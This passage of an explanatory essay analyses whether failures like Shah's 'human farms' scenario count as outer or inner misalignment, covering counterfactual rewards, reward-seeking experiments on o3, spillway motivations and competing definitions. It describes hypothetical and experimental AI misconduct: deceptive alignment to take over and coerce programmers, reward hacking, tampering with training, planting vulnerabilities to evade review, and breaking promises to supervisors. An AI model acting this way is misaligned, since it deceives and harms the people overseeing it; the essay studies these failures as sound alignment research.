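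### Which queries recover a fact about training?

The most direct evidence about InstructGPT would be the comparisons its labellers made. Ouyang and colleagues marked 6.9% of the reward model's training prompts as sensitive, though that category is probably much broader than requests for help with crime. If OpenAI searched the archive and found that labellers had chosen between tips and refusals for similar requests, those choices would be records of feedback, and only extending them to shoplifting would be conjecture.

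Running the saved reward model also recovers a fact, and the commenter is right about this. The network used to train InstructGPT would have given the shoplifting advice a particular score, whether or not that score makes sense. If the developers updated the network during training, they must also say which version they mean. Training a new network on the old comparisons produces another extrapolation rather than recovering the original score, though training several such networks can show how much the comparisons leave undetermined.

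Asking people always creates a new judgement. That judgement can still be good evidence about training if the case is familiar, the instructions and available information are the same, the system hasn't influenced the people, and there are enough of them to estimate how opinions divide. These conditions are easy to meet for an ordinary pull request but fail badly for the farms, where a programmer just released might reject even useful code from the AI that had imprisoned them. There is also no saved reward model to run, because the programmers rewarded the AI directly by merging its code.

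Whether a rater's answer is part of the training feedback can depend on when the rater is asked. In a method that Google DeepMind (2019) described, a system invents hypothetical behaviour and asks a user to score it before any agent acts in the real environment. A network learns from these scores, and the agent then learns from the network. The user forms new judgements when asked, as a labeller questioned after a failure would, but these judgements help train the agent, so nobody has to guess later what the user would have said about those cases.

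Suppose OpenAI ran both queries on the shoplifting advice and found that the saved reward model scores the tips above a refusal, while the original labellers, following their training instructions, mostly prefer the refusal. The failure is outer if the design objective was the reward model's score and inner if it was the labellers' judgement. An engineer might reject both labels and say that the reward model generalised badly from correct feedback. Both queries would have produced an answer, as the commenter said, but the developers would still have to decide which one defined the reward.

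## Does a reward that was never given matter at all?

The commenter who proposed querying the raters had a second objection. Even if everyone agreed on the reward that a captive programmer's merge would have earned, it would still have had "no causal influence" on the AI, because nobody gave it during training. The commenter therefore thought it silly to use that reward to classify the AI's failures. Shah replied that this was another good reason to be sceptical of classifying failures by comparing objectives.

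### Why training can't respond to a missing reward

In a simple form of reinforcement learning, each action changes the system's parameters $\theta$ as follows:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} + \alpha \, r(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

The last factor is the direction of change that makes action $a$ more likely in situation $s$, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. A reward of 2 moves the parameters twice as far as a reward of 1, and a negative reward moves them the other way. The formula uses only one value of the reward function, the reward for the action the system just took.

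Two copies of a system can be trained with reward functions that agree on everything that comes up in training but disagree elsewhere. If both copies start with the same parameters and use the same random numbers, they take the same first action. They get the same reward and the same update, so their parameters still match when they choose a second action. The same reasoning applies to every later step, so the finished systems are identical and will behave identically even in situations where the two reward functions disagree.

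The four reward functions that fit Shah's story would therefore all have produced the same AI and the same farms. Even a clause saying that coerced merges get no reward would not have prevented the farms, because no coerced merge occurred in training. Shah makes the same point in the original post, that if feedback is wrong only on hypothetical inputs, fixing it doesn't change the AI. Ngo had made a similar observation in *Outer vs inner misalignment*, that if training has stopped, the cause of a policy's misbehaviour can't depend on how people evaluate the original reward function in the new environment.

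When a reward model does the scoring, some outputs never receive a human judgement, even in training. InstructGPT's labellers never saw most of the answers that the reward model scored. The judgements they would have made of those answers affected training only through the comparisons they had already made.

The argument holds the actual rewards fixed, but a real change to the feedback process would usually alter actual and hypothetical rewards together. If OpenAI had told its labellers to put harmlessness first, the labellers might have rejected the shoplifting advice, and they would also have judged some of the real training examples differently. The new instructions would then have changed both the hypothetical verdict and InstructGPT's behaviour, without the verdict causing the change in behaviour. A hypothetical reward can therefore be evidence about the actual rewards. If labellers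 would have approved the shoplifting advice, they may well have approved similar answers in training, and OpenAI could look for those. This inference fails for the farms, because Shah stipulates that all the training feedback was correct.

The causal argument proves that a missing reward doesn't explain why a system misbehaved, but that reward may still be useful for judging the behaviour. An examiner can grade a student's answers with a marking scheme the student has never seen, even though the scheme can't explain those answers. In CoinRun, the reward of 0 for skipping a moved coin played no part in teaching the agent to run right, but it shows that the agent failed at the task defined by the code. We may not need such a grade, though, since we can see that human farms are terrible without knowing what reward they would have earned.

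### Reward as a chisel

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, goes further in *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* (2022). The essay criticises a plan in which developers first find a reward that captures what people want, then train an AI to care only about maximising it. Turner thinks this confuses a tool with its product. Rewarding an agent for putting away trash strengthens whatever computations led it to do so. Turner compares the reward to a chisel, which doesn't have to look like the statue it shapes, and the reward likewise doesn't have to match the goals that developers want the agent to have.

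On this view, developers need training rewards that produce an AI with no desire to build human farms, but they don't necessarily need a reward function that gives the right answer for such farms. Turner also thinks that an AI devoted to its evaluations would be dangerous even if developers tried hard to make the evaluations accurate. Suppose an AI cares about how many diamonds an evaluator expects its plan to produce. It has a reason to search for plans that fool the evaluator, whereas an AI that cares about diamonds themselves does not. Turner is 95% confident that some inputs to such an evaluation would score well for reasons unrelated to diamonds.

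The missing rewards for strange plans then matter mainly if the AI searches for plans with high evaluations. Turner thought trained agents probably wouldn't end up primarily pursuing their own reward, and pointed to people, who didn't get their values by adopting a carefully specified objective. But people are only one example, and developers can know that reward shapes motivation without knowing which rewards will produce which motivations.

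### Predicting behaviour from the training history

Brown and Young tried to work out that relationship for their maze agents. They first trained 108 agents, 12 to find a single object and 96 to find one object and then another. They later added 190 agents trained with irrelevant objects in some mazes. They ran each agent 100 times on every pair of test objects, some of which had a colour or shape that no agent had been rewarded for reaching.

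The latent policy gradients method represents an agent's motivations by a few numbers instead of the network's 4.8 million parameters. Each colour and shape has a value, and an object's value is the sum of its features' values. The method simulates training by raising the goal object's value towards a target and dividing the increase among the object's features.

A simplified version with made-up numbers shows how this works. Suppose all values start at 0, the target is 4, and both features of an object change equally. Training on a red cross gives red and cross a value of 2 each. If the agent then trains on a red ring, that object already has a value of 2 because it is red. The remaining 2 is divided between red and ring:

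| Training history | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Red ring only | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Red cross, then red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The example reproduces patterns that Brown and Young observed in real agents. The value of the cross survives the second stage of training, the repeated feature becomes stronger, and the ring gains less value than it would have gained alone. If the agents later choose between a blue cross and a blue ring, the agent in the third row favours the cross by odds of about 2.7 to 1 ($e^{2-1}$), and the agent in the last row favours the ring by the same odds. We get these predictions without assigning a reward to either blue object.

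The full method lets some features gain value faster than others, and training on one feature can change the value of another. It uses 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents. Brown and Young fitted them to agents with one stage of training, and the method still predicted the choices of agents with two stages. It did better than a version that used only the most recent goal. A version that left out the order of the goals did nearly as well as the full method, so order seems to explain only a small part of the variation.

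These results come from one kind of network, one training algorithm and one run per training history. The objects also divide neatly into colours and shapes, while "useful code" has no such neat division. But the study does what the causal argument recommends by predicting behaviour in new situations from the rewards given in training and the network's inductive bias.

### Scoring everything a policy might do

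Davidad's December 2022 plan needs the missing rewards because developers use them before deployment. Its scoring function, $J$, covers everything a policy would do, including in rare situations that training never sampled. Ideally, the developers would also have a mathematical proof that their chosen policy is nearly optimal according to $J$.

Suppose two policies behave perfectly in training, but one would build farms in a situation that arises in one deployment out of a thousand. If good behaviour earns 1 and the farms earn 0, the policies score 1 and 0.999 when $J$ averages over deployments. When $J$ takes the worst case, they score 1 and 0, and the developers reject the second policy. But if $J$ gives coerced merges a reward of 1, the farms earn 1 too, and both policies score 1 either way. The reward for the farms then determines whether the dangerous policy passes, even though that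 reward had no effect on how either policy learned.

This is a good reply to the claim that rewards absent from training never matter. It doesn't contradict the argument about parameter updates, because the missing rewards affect which policy the developers choose to deploy. Davidad also argued that $J$ needs no special test for deception, because a dangerous deceptive policy must do something bad in some course of events, and $J$ can give that course of events a low score.

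$J$ is hard to define and calculate because it requires a formal model of the world and a definition of good and bad outcomes. One critic thought it extremely probable that some policies would score well on $J$ while doing bad things. Davidad agreed that this was true of most such functions and considered it a fault in the function. Another critic thought that modelling the environment accurately enough was hopelessly intractable. Davidad replied that the model needn't be perfect, because if its probability for every event is within one percentage point of the truth, its errors can add at most one percentage point to the chance of disaster. That bound is helpful if developers can establish it, but they would have to do so for a world that includes the AI's own influence on people.

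The developers in Shah's story had no such function and made no such check. The reward they never gave was not part of any decision, so davidad's plan gives them no reason to use it to explain the farms afterwards.

### When training continues

A missing reward can also become an actual one if the AI keeps learning after deployment, as Cursor's Composer does. If Shah's AI learned this way, the reward for a coerced merge couldn't explain why it built its first farm, but it might help to explain why it built a second. Under a rule that penalised coerced merges, the same training would push the AI away from building more farms.

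The same reasoning applies if developers add new situations to training before deployment, such as the CoinRun levels with a moved coin. If the code had rewarded reaching the wall, those levels would have reinforced the failure. Developers who know what reward a missing situation would have produced can therefore predict what training on it would do, even though that reward had no influence on the system they already have.

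How much later rewards matter depends on how easily the system's goals change. *Outer vs inner misalignment* suggests that a very capable AI might learn so quickly from feedback that developers could soon correct its misbehaviour. But its goals might instead be hard to change, and a penalty might only teach it which misbehaviour humans are likely to catch. Ngo also cites alignment researcher Paul Christiano's point that even excellent feedback may come too late if an AI can start a catastrophe in a few steps. The farms are probably such a case, since the people who should penalise the AI are already its captives. One commenter on Ngo's post expected an AI in that position to tamper with its training so that penalties had no effect.

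### Systems that try to get reward

An AI might also learn to care about reward itself. In a new situation, it would then have to estimate what would be rewarded, and its estimate would influence its behaviour even if nobody was going to reward it. Turner thought this kind of motivation unlikely to dominate, but more recent experiments suggest that some training encourages it.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied partly trained versions of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, from a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They wanted to know whether the model was trying to satisfy its developers or its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. These motivations lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

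To separate them, the researchers changed what the model believed. They trained one copy on invented documents in which OpenAI's grader rewards completing tasks at all costs, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. They trained another copy on documents that swapped the two preferences. The documents didn't describe how an AI behaves, so the copies had no example to imitate. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete a coding task.

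| Version of o3 | Broke promise: grader wants task completed | Broke promise: grader wants honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, and a second test, about falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. Before reading any documents, the late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time. The experiment made it keep its promise most of the time by convincing it that the grader wanted honesty.

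The researchers also tested harmless preferences, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in code. Over the training run, the grader's preferences gained influence relative to those of users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law. The results changed much less over training when the researchers set the other three against one another, which suggests that the model wasn't just becoming more responsive to authority in general. But this evidence comes from a single training run, and learning from the documents may have changed the model in unintended ways. Højmark and colleagues also cite evidence from a newer model, Claude Fable 5, which behaved differently and earned less reward in training when Anthropic suppressed its internal representation of a grader.

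These findings slightly change the causal argument. Because the documents about o3's grader were deliberately false, the difference between the two copies can come from their beliefs about the grader but not from its real preferences. An unseen reward still has no influence of its own, but a system's estimate of that reward can strongly influence its behaviour. To predict what such a system will do, developers need to know what it thinks would be rewarded, which may differ from what they or their raters would say.

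### What counts as reward when nobody is giving any?

Højmark and colleagues warn that the approval a reward-seeking model has been pursuing is "undefined" if no grader is present. Alex Mallen, in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026), also sees "genuine ambiguity" about what such a system would do in deployment. It might act as though it were still in training.

Suppose the system thinks there is a 1% chance that its current task is part of training. It might ignore the 99% chance that it isn't, and do whatever would be rewarded if it were. Or it might give its desire for reward only 1% of the usual weight and act mostly on its other motivations. Mallen suggests that training could favour the first kind of system, because the second may put in less effort when it mistakes a training task for a real one. This pressure could be weak, though, if the system was never as confident during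 training that a task was real as it later becomes in deployment.

A system that acts as if it were in training still needs some idea of what reward is. *Fitness-Seekers* includes systems that want a high value of the number used in training and systems that want the score a reward model would assign. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* separates the number used in training from the copy stored in a log file. A system that wanted only a high number in the log could edit the file without changing how training affected it. These versions of reward may all agree in ordinary training, so the system's experience need not favour any one of them.

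Shah's problem of choosing a counterfactual then becomes a practical one for the AI. If it understands reward as the approval of a free programmer, it has a reason to write useful code, but if it understands reward as a merge, however obtained, it has a reason to build the farms. The AI's choice would therefore help determine whether the disaster happens, while an observer choosing afterward would change only the label.

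Reward may not keep guiding a very capable system. Mallen expects the concept of reward to apply poorly in many unfamiliar situations, such as when the AI could take full control of the reward process, and thinks other goals may replace reward as the AI reflects. A follow-up to the o3 study, *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* (2026), distinguishes models that want a grader's approval for its own sake from those that want it as a means to something else, and suggests that current models are mostly the first kind. A model of the second kind would have no reason to care what a grader would have approved once graders could no longer affect its plans.

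Developers could try to settle the ambiguity in advance by telling the AI what its reward will be. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* (2026) proposes training models to want a high score on the current task, in the hope that flawed rewards will strengthen this fairly harmless desire instead of a more dangerous one. The score is whatever the developers say it is, not a number stored on a computer. The proposal compares this score to a grade for a student who takes pride in meeting the teacher's standards, even if the teacher records the wrong mark.

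In training, the scoring rule would be the ordinary reward. In deployment, the developers would tell the model that it gets the maximum score whatever it does, as long as it doesn't behave dangerously. If such a model couldn't get a program to pass its tests in training, it might end the test program early to get a passing score. In deployment, cheating would gain it nothing, so it could try to fix the program and tell the user if it failed. Here the developers choose the missing reward so that the model's desire for a high score no longer affects its decisions.

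The plan depends on the model believing that it is guaranteed the maximum score. It also depends on the model having better motivations to act on once the score is guaranteed, and Redwood Research worries that the desire for a high score might displace those motivations during training. Some cheating may also be a habit unrelated to wanting a score, and a guaranteed maximum wouldn't stop it. A model might even stop working hard, because it learned many of its skills while pursuing a higher score. *Early-stage empirical work on “spillway motivations”* (2026) reports preliminary results that the approach can reduce cheating after training, even when training has rewarded cheating.

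## Can failures be sorted without the missing rewards?

The human farms come from a quiz with two scenarios. Some months before the January 2023 post, Shah posed both to a group of at least ten full-time alignment researchers and asked whether each was outer or inner misalignment. Scenario 1 is the story told so far. Scenario 2 has the same events but adds that the AI had noticed it was in training and was already planning to take over the world and build the farms. It wrote useful pull requests to trick the programmers into thinking it was helpful.

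A majority called Scenario 1 outer misalignment, and almost everyone called Scenario 2 inner misalignment. Shah pointed out that this can't be right, because Scenario 2 is Scenario 1 with more information. Anyone sure that Scenario 2 is inner misalignment must call Scenario 1 inner or ambiguous. The usual two-part test doesn't explain the difference, since we can't infer from the AI's motives in training what reward a captive programmer's merge would have earned.

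The answers could be consistent if the researchers thought deception unlikely. Let $p$ be the probability that an AI which ends up building farms was deceiving its programmers in training. Someone who thinks deception makes the failure inner must believe that Scenario 1 has at least a probability $p$ of being inner. "Outer" may be a fair summary if $p$ is 5%, but not if it is 50%. One commenter reasoned roughly like this, and thought Scenario 1 was ambiguous but much more likely to be outer. Shah doubted that this explained most of the answers, because most people would probably find deception reasonably likely in such a story.

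Shah suspected that people were reacting to how each scenario was told, calling the failure outer if the story mentioned only the training process and inner if it described the AI's reasoning. But most such disasters involve both a training process that produced a misaligned AI and an AI whose reasoning led to harm. The quiz is weak evidence about the field because it was small and informal, and people changed their minds fairly quickly when they discussed it. It is more useful as a test for other ways of classifying failures. A good method should treat the two scenarios consistently, and ideally it shouldn't need to specify what reward a captive's merge would have received.

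### Judging the actual feedback

One method Shah considered classifies a failure by the feedback on the training data. The failure is outer if the raters gave bad feedback, and inner if their feedback was good but the system still behaved badly in new situations. Shah stipulates that the programmers judged every pull request correctly, so we can classify both scenarios as inner without knowing what reward a captive's merge would have received.

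These labels also suggest what to fix. Developers can respond to an outer failure by improving the feedback, and to an inner one by training on more varied situations or changing the system's inductive bias. The two-part test is a worse guide because it can classify a failure as outer when the only faulty rewards are ones nobody gave, and correcting those wouldn't change the AI.

If we judge only the feedback an AI received in training, we don't need to know what reward it would have received in new situations, but we may still need to know what it would have received for other actions in the same situations. Suppose a user requests a feature that would create a security hole. The AI adds it, a programmer merges the change, and the AI gets a reward of 1. To decide whether this was good feedback, we may need to know what reward the AI would have received for leaving the feature out and explaining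 the danger. Training pushed the AI towards adding the hole if that reward would have been 0, but not if it would have been 1.

That question is easier than the one about the farms, because the request really came up and the programmer was free. But a different action can also create a different situation. Perhaps the AI could have locked a programmer in the office during training and demanded a merge. That merge would also be coerced, so we know no more about its reward than about the rewards in the farms. To avoid this problem, we have to consider only ordinary alternatives, such as other changes to the code.

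The verdict also depends on what "good feedback" means. So far it has meant rewarding good outputs and not bad ones. Shah also considers a stricter definition, in which feedback should reward a good output only if the AI produced it for good reasons. Under this definition, the programmers in Scenario 2 gave bad feedback, because they rewarded useful code that the AI had written to trick them. The failure is therefore outer, which reverses the verdict almost everyone gave. Scenario 1 becomes ambiguous, because we don't know why the AI wrote useful code.

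It may seem unfair to fault programmers for missing motives they couldn't see. For tasks with a precise formal definition, Shah suggests a standard that allows for such limits. Raters would have to notice every problem that someone could credibly demonstrate to a checker with limited computing time. If a back door were too well hidden to be demonstrated this way, merging it would count as good feedback under this standard but bad feedback under the first definition.

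A commenter objected that the method leaves out some failures, because a superintelligent AI might cause a catastrophe during training even with good feedback and no change in the kind of situation it faced. Shah replied that we can choose the moment when the AI starts to carry out its plan, and treat everything before that moment as training and everything after as the test. The commenter answered that the later situations could be identical to earlier ones, in which case "failure to generalise" would be an odd description. Shah agreed that the name would then be misleading, but thought the classification was still well defined and didn't expect such a case to arise.

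Mixed feedback is a more common problem. Shah asked how many pieces of bad feedback it takes for a failure to count as outer. In the coding data that Rajan audited, a language model judged 6.9% of the rewarded attempts to be wrong. If an agent trained on those data later sabotaged a user's software, we couldn't tell from this figure whether the wrong attempts contributed.

### Looking for the main cause

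Ngo's second definition in *Outer vs inner misalignment* addresses this by sorting failures according to their main cause. A failure is outer if the main cause was incorrect training rewards, and inner if it was the system's inductive bias. Ngo acknowledges that both contribute to everything a policy does, and suggests making the definition more precise by measuring how much the developers would have had to change the training rewards to prevent the misbehaviour. The failure is clearly outer if correcting a few examples would have been enough, and clearly inner if the inductive bias was so strong that changing the rewards would have been very difficult or ineffective.

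This works well for CoinRun, where moving some coins reduced the failure without any change to the reward rule, so the failure was inner. Composer's broken tool calls are an equally clear case of an outer failure, because the engineers fixed them by correcting the rewards.

The measure still relies on a counterfactual, but this one concerns what system a different set of rewards would have produced. Developers can investigate that by retraining the system. Ngo also mentions techniques that estimate how much each training example contributed to a particular output. Neither approach requires anyone to decide what reward a captive's merge should receive.

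In Scenario 1, none of the training rewards were incorrect, so they can't have been the main cause, and the failure is inner. Measuring how much the rewards would need to change to prevent the failure could give a different answer. Perhaps the AI would never have built farms if the programmers had given a small bonus for changes that were easy to undo. A small change to the rewards would then have prevented the disaster, which suggests an outer failure.

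In Scenario 2, the AI submits the same useful code that an honest AI would, so a reward based only on the code can't penalise one AI without the other. This makes the failure inner. Ngo notes that some speculative proposals would base rewards partly on the network's internal activity. If these worked, developers could penalise deceptive reasoning directly, and a failure to do so would count as outer. Ngo accepts that the boundary would move as techniques improved, and sees this as an advantage because an inner failure is easier to fix once it can be identified as a fault in the rewards.

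Shah thought this approach was an improvement but pointed out that failures often have no single root cause. Suppose an AI misbehaves in 40% of its test runs. Correcting its training rewards would reduce this to 2%, and so would training it on more varied situations with the old rewards. Nearly every failure depended on both the incorrect rewards and the limited range of training situations, so it would be arbitrary to call either one the main cause.

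*My preferred framings for reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation* (2023) gives several examples of this. In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, the hiders learned to throw a ramp out of the playing area, which took away a tool the seekers needed to win. People usually blame the reward because it encouraged the trick, but the training environment was also at fault because the trick relied on a glitch in the game.

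The post suggests three possible causes even for CoinRun: the coin's fixed position, the lack of a bonus for speed, and an algorithm that may have settled on one strategy too soon. The second is not very convincing, since an agent that ran right as fast as possible would also have earned a speed bonus in the original levels. More importantly for the quiz, the post finds no clear place for deceptive alignment, where a system behaves well in training because it plans to pursue other goals later. It suggests that the learning algorithm may be at fault, or that developers may need an extra component to inspect the network. So people who look for root causes may still disagree about Scenario 2.

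### Asking what perfect training would produce

Some definitions are based on what training would produce if it worked perfectly, regardless of how it actually went. In *Clarifying Inner Alignment Terminology*, Hubinger (2020) calls a reward function outer aligned if every model that performs optimally on it, with perfect training and unlimited data, has an acceptable objective. An objective is acceptable if a model that pursued it without mistakes would do nothing people would judge bad. "Unlimited data" covers everything the model ever encounters, including in deployment.

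On this definition, Hubinger considers deceptive alignment an inner failure. A deceptive model must eventually act against the reward function it pretended to follow, so it can't be optimal on all the data. But whether the AI in Scenario 2 acts against its reward function depends on the reward for a captive's merge. If that reward is 0, the AI loses reward by building farms, and the failure is inner, as Hubinger expects. If it is 1, an AI that builds farms may be optimal, so the reward function isn't outer aligned. The classification of Scenario 1 depends on the same missing reward. Hubinger accepted in the comments that a reward function might not be well defined over the whole world, and that the concept of outer alignment then starts to break down.

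John Wentworth's *"Inner Alignment Failures" Which Are Actually Outer Alignment Failures* (2020) takes the average over the training distribution only. The optimal policy is

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{train}}\left[\sum_t r_t\right],$$

which means the policy with the highest expected total reward in training. Suppose that training produces a policy that later behaves badly. If the policy is optimal in this sense, the training objective gave the highest possible score to a bad policy, so the failure is outer. If it isn't optimal, training failed to find the best policy. It follows that, when training fully succeeds, every failure to generalise to deployment is outer, including deception.

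Wentworth illustrates this with evolution, which "trained" humans to reproduce. Birth control pills didn't exist in the ancestral environment, so wanting them didn't reduce reproduction there. Evolution's objective didn't match success in the modern environment, which makes birth control an outer failure. Wentworth calls masturbation an inner failure because it was available all along and presumably wasted some effort, so more complete optimisation would have removed it.

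On this view, both scenarios in the quiz are outer failures if the AI earned as much reward as possible in training. But checking this requires comparing the AI's policy with every other policy, including one that would have captured programmers during training. That policy might have earned more if coerced merges were rewarded, so we would need to know the reward for a coerced merge to tell whether training had fully succeeded.

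In the comments, Ngo objected that the training environment is never identical to deployment, so in practice Wentworth's definition would make every problem an outer one. Wentworth replied that a system only has to cope with the changes that matter, and that some methods aim to do that. Wentworth was also willing to split the outer problem into two questions: whether good policies would get high reward on the deployment distribution, and whether policies that do well in training also do well in deployment. The first question explicitly depends on the missing rewards. So does the definition Ngo offered in the same exchange, under which bad behaviour is an outer problem if the training reward function "or a natural generalisation of it" would have rewarded it highly. Wentworth later added a note accepting that the others had drawn the distinction in a reasonable place but had given it misleading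 names.

Shah, who also took part in the discussion, preferred to define outer alignment as having a reward function that encourages good behaviour on the training distribution, and inner alignment as good behaviour by the learned policy on the deployment distribution. Under these definitions, both scenarios are inner alignment failures. Classifying them doesn't require the missing rewards, because inner alignment depends on what the AI does, not on what reward it would get.

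Shah used an agent in a grid world to show why one half of the definition has to cover new situations. None of the training maps contain lava, but the reward function gives +100 for entering it. The trained agent walks into lava whenever it finds some. The reward function looks fine if we check it only on the training maps, and the agent looks fine if we check it only against the reward function. Shah's version detects the failure because it includes what the agent does on a map with lava.

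The lava case is therefore an inner failure on Shah's definition, although most programmers would want to correct the +100. This classification makes some sense because the agent never received the +100, so that number can't explain why it seeks lava. But "inner" then means little more than that a system with sound training rewards behaved badly after deployment, and the label explains little about why.

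Another commenter thought it unrealistic to require every optimal policy to be safe. They called a failure outer if training generally couldn't have produced an aligned model, and inner if some optimal model is aligned but the data favour a misaligned one. Both scenarios are inner failures by this definition, because an AI that honestly wrote useful code would have earned full reward from Shah's programmers. The distinction helps developers decide whether to change the objective or the data.

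Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, replace the two labels with a measurement. Like Wentworth, they consider the scoring rule and the training situations together. They divide what the designers want into many requirements, each with its own scoring rule, range of situations and threshold for acceptable performance. A self-driving car might have to imitate human drivers in ordinary traffic and also avoid collisions in rare emergencies. Imitating human drivers better than the threshold requires can't make up for failing the collision requirement.

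Developers train the system on some requirements and test it on others. The "mis-alignment gap" is the difference between how badly the system misses its thresholds on the whole population of requirements and on the training requirements. With losses scaled from 0 to 1, the simplest method in the paper needs 3,506 new requirements, with ten examples of each, and the same number of examples from the training requirements to estimate the gap to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. Developers can use the estimate to judge how well good performance carries over from the training requirements, without having to call a failure inner or outer. But they can't detect the farms this way unless someone has written a requirement that covers the coercion of reviewers, and whoever writes it has to decide how to score a coerced merge.

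### How researchers use the labels now

None of these proposals has replaced the two categories. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) used both, though it found little evidence that goal misgeneralisation was a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose systems. The 2026 report keeps them. It illustrates misspecification with an experiment in which human feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no more accurate. Neither this example nor CoinRun, which illustrates misgeneralisation, requires a difficult counterfactual. In the experiment the fault appeared in the actual feedback, and in CoinRun a program computes the reward.

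In the Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) are more cautious about separating the causes. They distinguish incorrect training inputs from flawed "cognition" that has other causes, such as inductive bias, but warn that the two "may not be clearly separable". In one of their hypothetical cases, another AI writes pull requests. Its reward depends on how many are deployed, and getting them deployed becomes its goal. It writes mediocre tests that its code can easily pass, and takes shortcuts when reviewers are unlikely to notice. Later, with more permissions and less oversight, it plants a vulnerability that lets it deploy code without review.

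Shah, Irpan and colleagues list faults of both kinds for this case. The inputs were incorrect because the AI earned rewards for code with subtle problems, and its cognition was flawed because it had learned to evade oversight in pursuit of deployments. Shah had helped classify a similar story as goal misgeneralization in 2022 and argued in 2023 that such cases were ambiguous. The new case differs from the farms in an important way because its reviewers made mistakes during training, so it includes bad feedback that was actually given.

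The paper also distinguishes the two categories by the state of the specification. Specification gaming comes from a flawed specification, and goal misgeneralization from an underspecified one, which fits several goals that agree on the training data but differ elsewhere. This helps with the farms because we don't have to ask which reward a captive's merge would have earned. Our diagnosis can be that training left that reward open, which would make both scenarios goal misgeneralization. But almost every specification leaves some rewards open, so this diagnosis applies very widely and doesn't explain why one system builds farms and another doesn't.

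Researchers also disagree about whether underspecification belongs under misspecification or misgeneralization. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* says that underspecification is often the cause of goal misspecification, and attributes misgeneralization to limited training data. If the designers of Shah's AI never decided whether coerced merges count, that omission would suggest misspecification according to this paper and misgeneralization according to DeepMind's. The two papers agree that both faults can occur together. The DeepMind paper cites an experiment in which faulty rewards taught models minor forms of specification gaming, such as telling users what they wanted to hear, and the models occasionally generalized from this to tampering with the code for their own reward.

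Recent papers also differ on Scenario 2. *AI Deception* (2025) introduces the inner alignment problem by assuming a perfect reward function, and presents deceptive alignment as a possible result of goal misgeneralization. Assuming a perfect reward function removes Shah's difficulty, because such a function would already assign a suitable value to the farms. Shah, Irpan and colleagues think that deceptive alignment requires both specification gaming and goal misgeneralization, along with greater capabilities. On their account, classifying Scenario 2 as either one alone would be misleading.

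Steven Byrnes, who studies how AI might learn like the human brain, still uses the labels. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), outer misalignment means that the reward function rewards behaviour immediately contrary to what the programmer wanted, or penalises behaviour the programmer did want. Inner misalignment arises because the system plans with a learned estimate of future reward, which can differ from the real reward in unfamiliar situations. A commenter who defended the labels under Shah's post used a similar definition and called both scenarios inner misalignment, because the AI was never rewarded in training for behaving against the programmers' intentions.

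Byrnes's clearest example of inner misalignment is a person who avoids an addictive drug. The brain's reward system would respond positively to the drug, but the person expects addiction to be bad and never takes it. That positive response is a counterfactual reward. It causes little trouble because, unlike a captive programmer's approval, the brain's response to a drug is a fairly stable biological fact, much as CoinRun's reward is a fact about its code.

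Byrnes also says the labels become much less useful if rewards depend on what the system is thinking as well as on its behaviour. Byrnes believes that purely behavioural rewards will eventually lead to scheming, because a penalty for lying looks the same as a penalty for getting caught. The commenter likewise called behaviour-only training almost certainly a terrible plan. So even these defenders expect the labels to matter less for the training they would recommend. Shah thought the labels could still apply to such training if "good feedback" meant feedback that encourages doing the right thing for the right reasons.

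### Classifying failures or organising plans

Shah concluded that people shouldn't try to classify arbitrary failures as outer or inner. Some are clear, such as CoastRunners and CoinRun, but many are not. Shah thought the distinction was more useful for organising a plan to build an aligned AI. In Shah's plan, developers first decide what counts as good feedback. They then build a process that gives such feedback for any situation and action. Finally, they look for new situations in which the AI would do something bad, and fix this by adding those situations to training or changing the system's inductive bias. The second and third steps roughly correspond to outer and inner alignment, respectively.

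Shah would avoid the two terms even there, because they seem to mislead people. For example, if good feedback requires good reasons, then inspecting the AI's reasoning for deception is part of building the feedback process, though most people would call it inner alignment. Shah suggested discussing the quality of the feedback, the range of training data, and what the AI knows that its overseers don't instead. Turner's *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems* goes further and rejects the two-part plan.

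A commenter on *My preferred framings* also separated describing failures from planning how to solve them, using the labels "inner" and "outer" as an example without arguing for them. Suppose a network is meant to recognise tanks in photographs but learns to distinguish sunny days from cloudy ones. Calling this failure "inner" or "outer" may not help anyone understand it. But someone could still plan to solve the inner and outer problems separately and combine the solutions, whereas a list of root causes doesn't suggest how to divide the work. The commenter added that a good division should make the parts easier than the whole, and that this one perhaps doesn't. In philosophy, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses reward mis-specification and goal misgeneralization as two reasons to worry that an AI might acquire bad goals, which doesn't require assigning every failure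 to one of them.

Ngo sees more value in applying the labels to failures, and recommends switching between definitions according to the purpose. This seems reasonable as long as people state which definition they are using. The two-part test is the easiest to connect with mainstream machine learning, though Ngo worries that relying on it draws too much attention to failures of existing systems. Judging the actual feedback is probably the best default after a real failure, because developers can examine the training data and act on what they find. They can correct any bad rewards and retrain the system to see whether the behaviour changes, but correcting the existing feedback won't help if it contains no bad rewards, as in both of Shah's scenarios.

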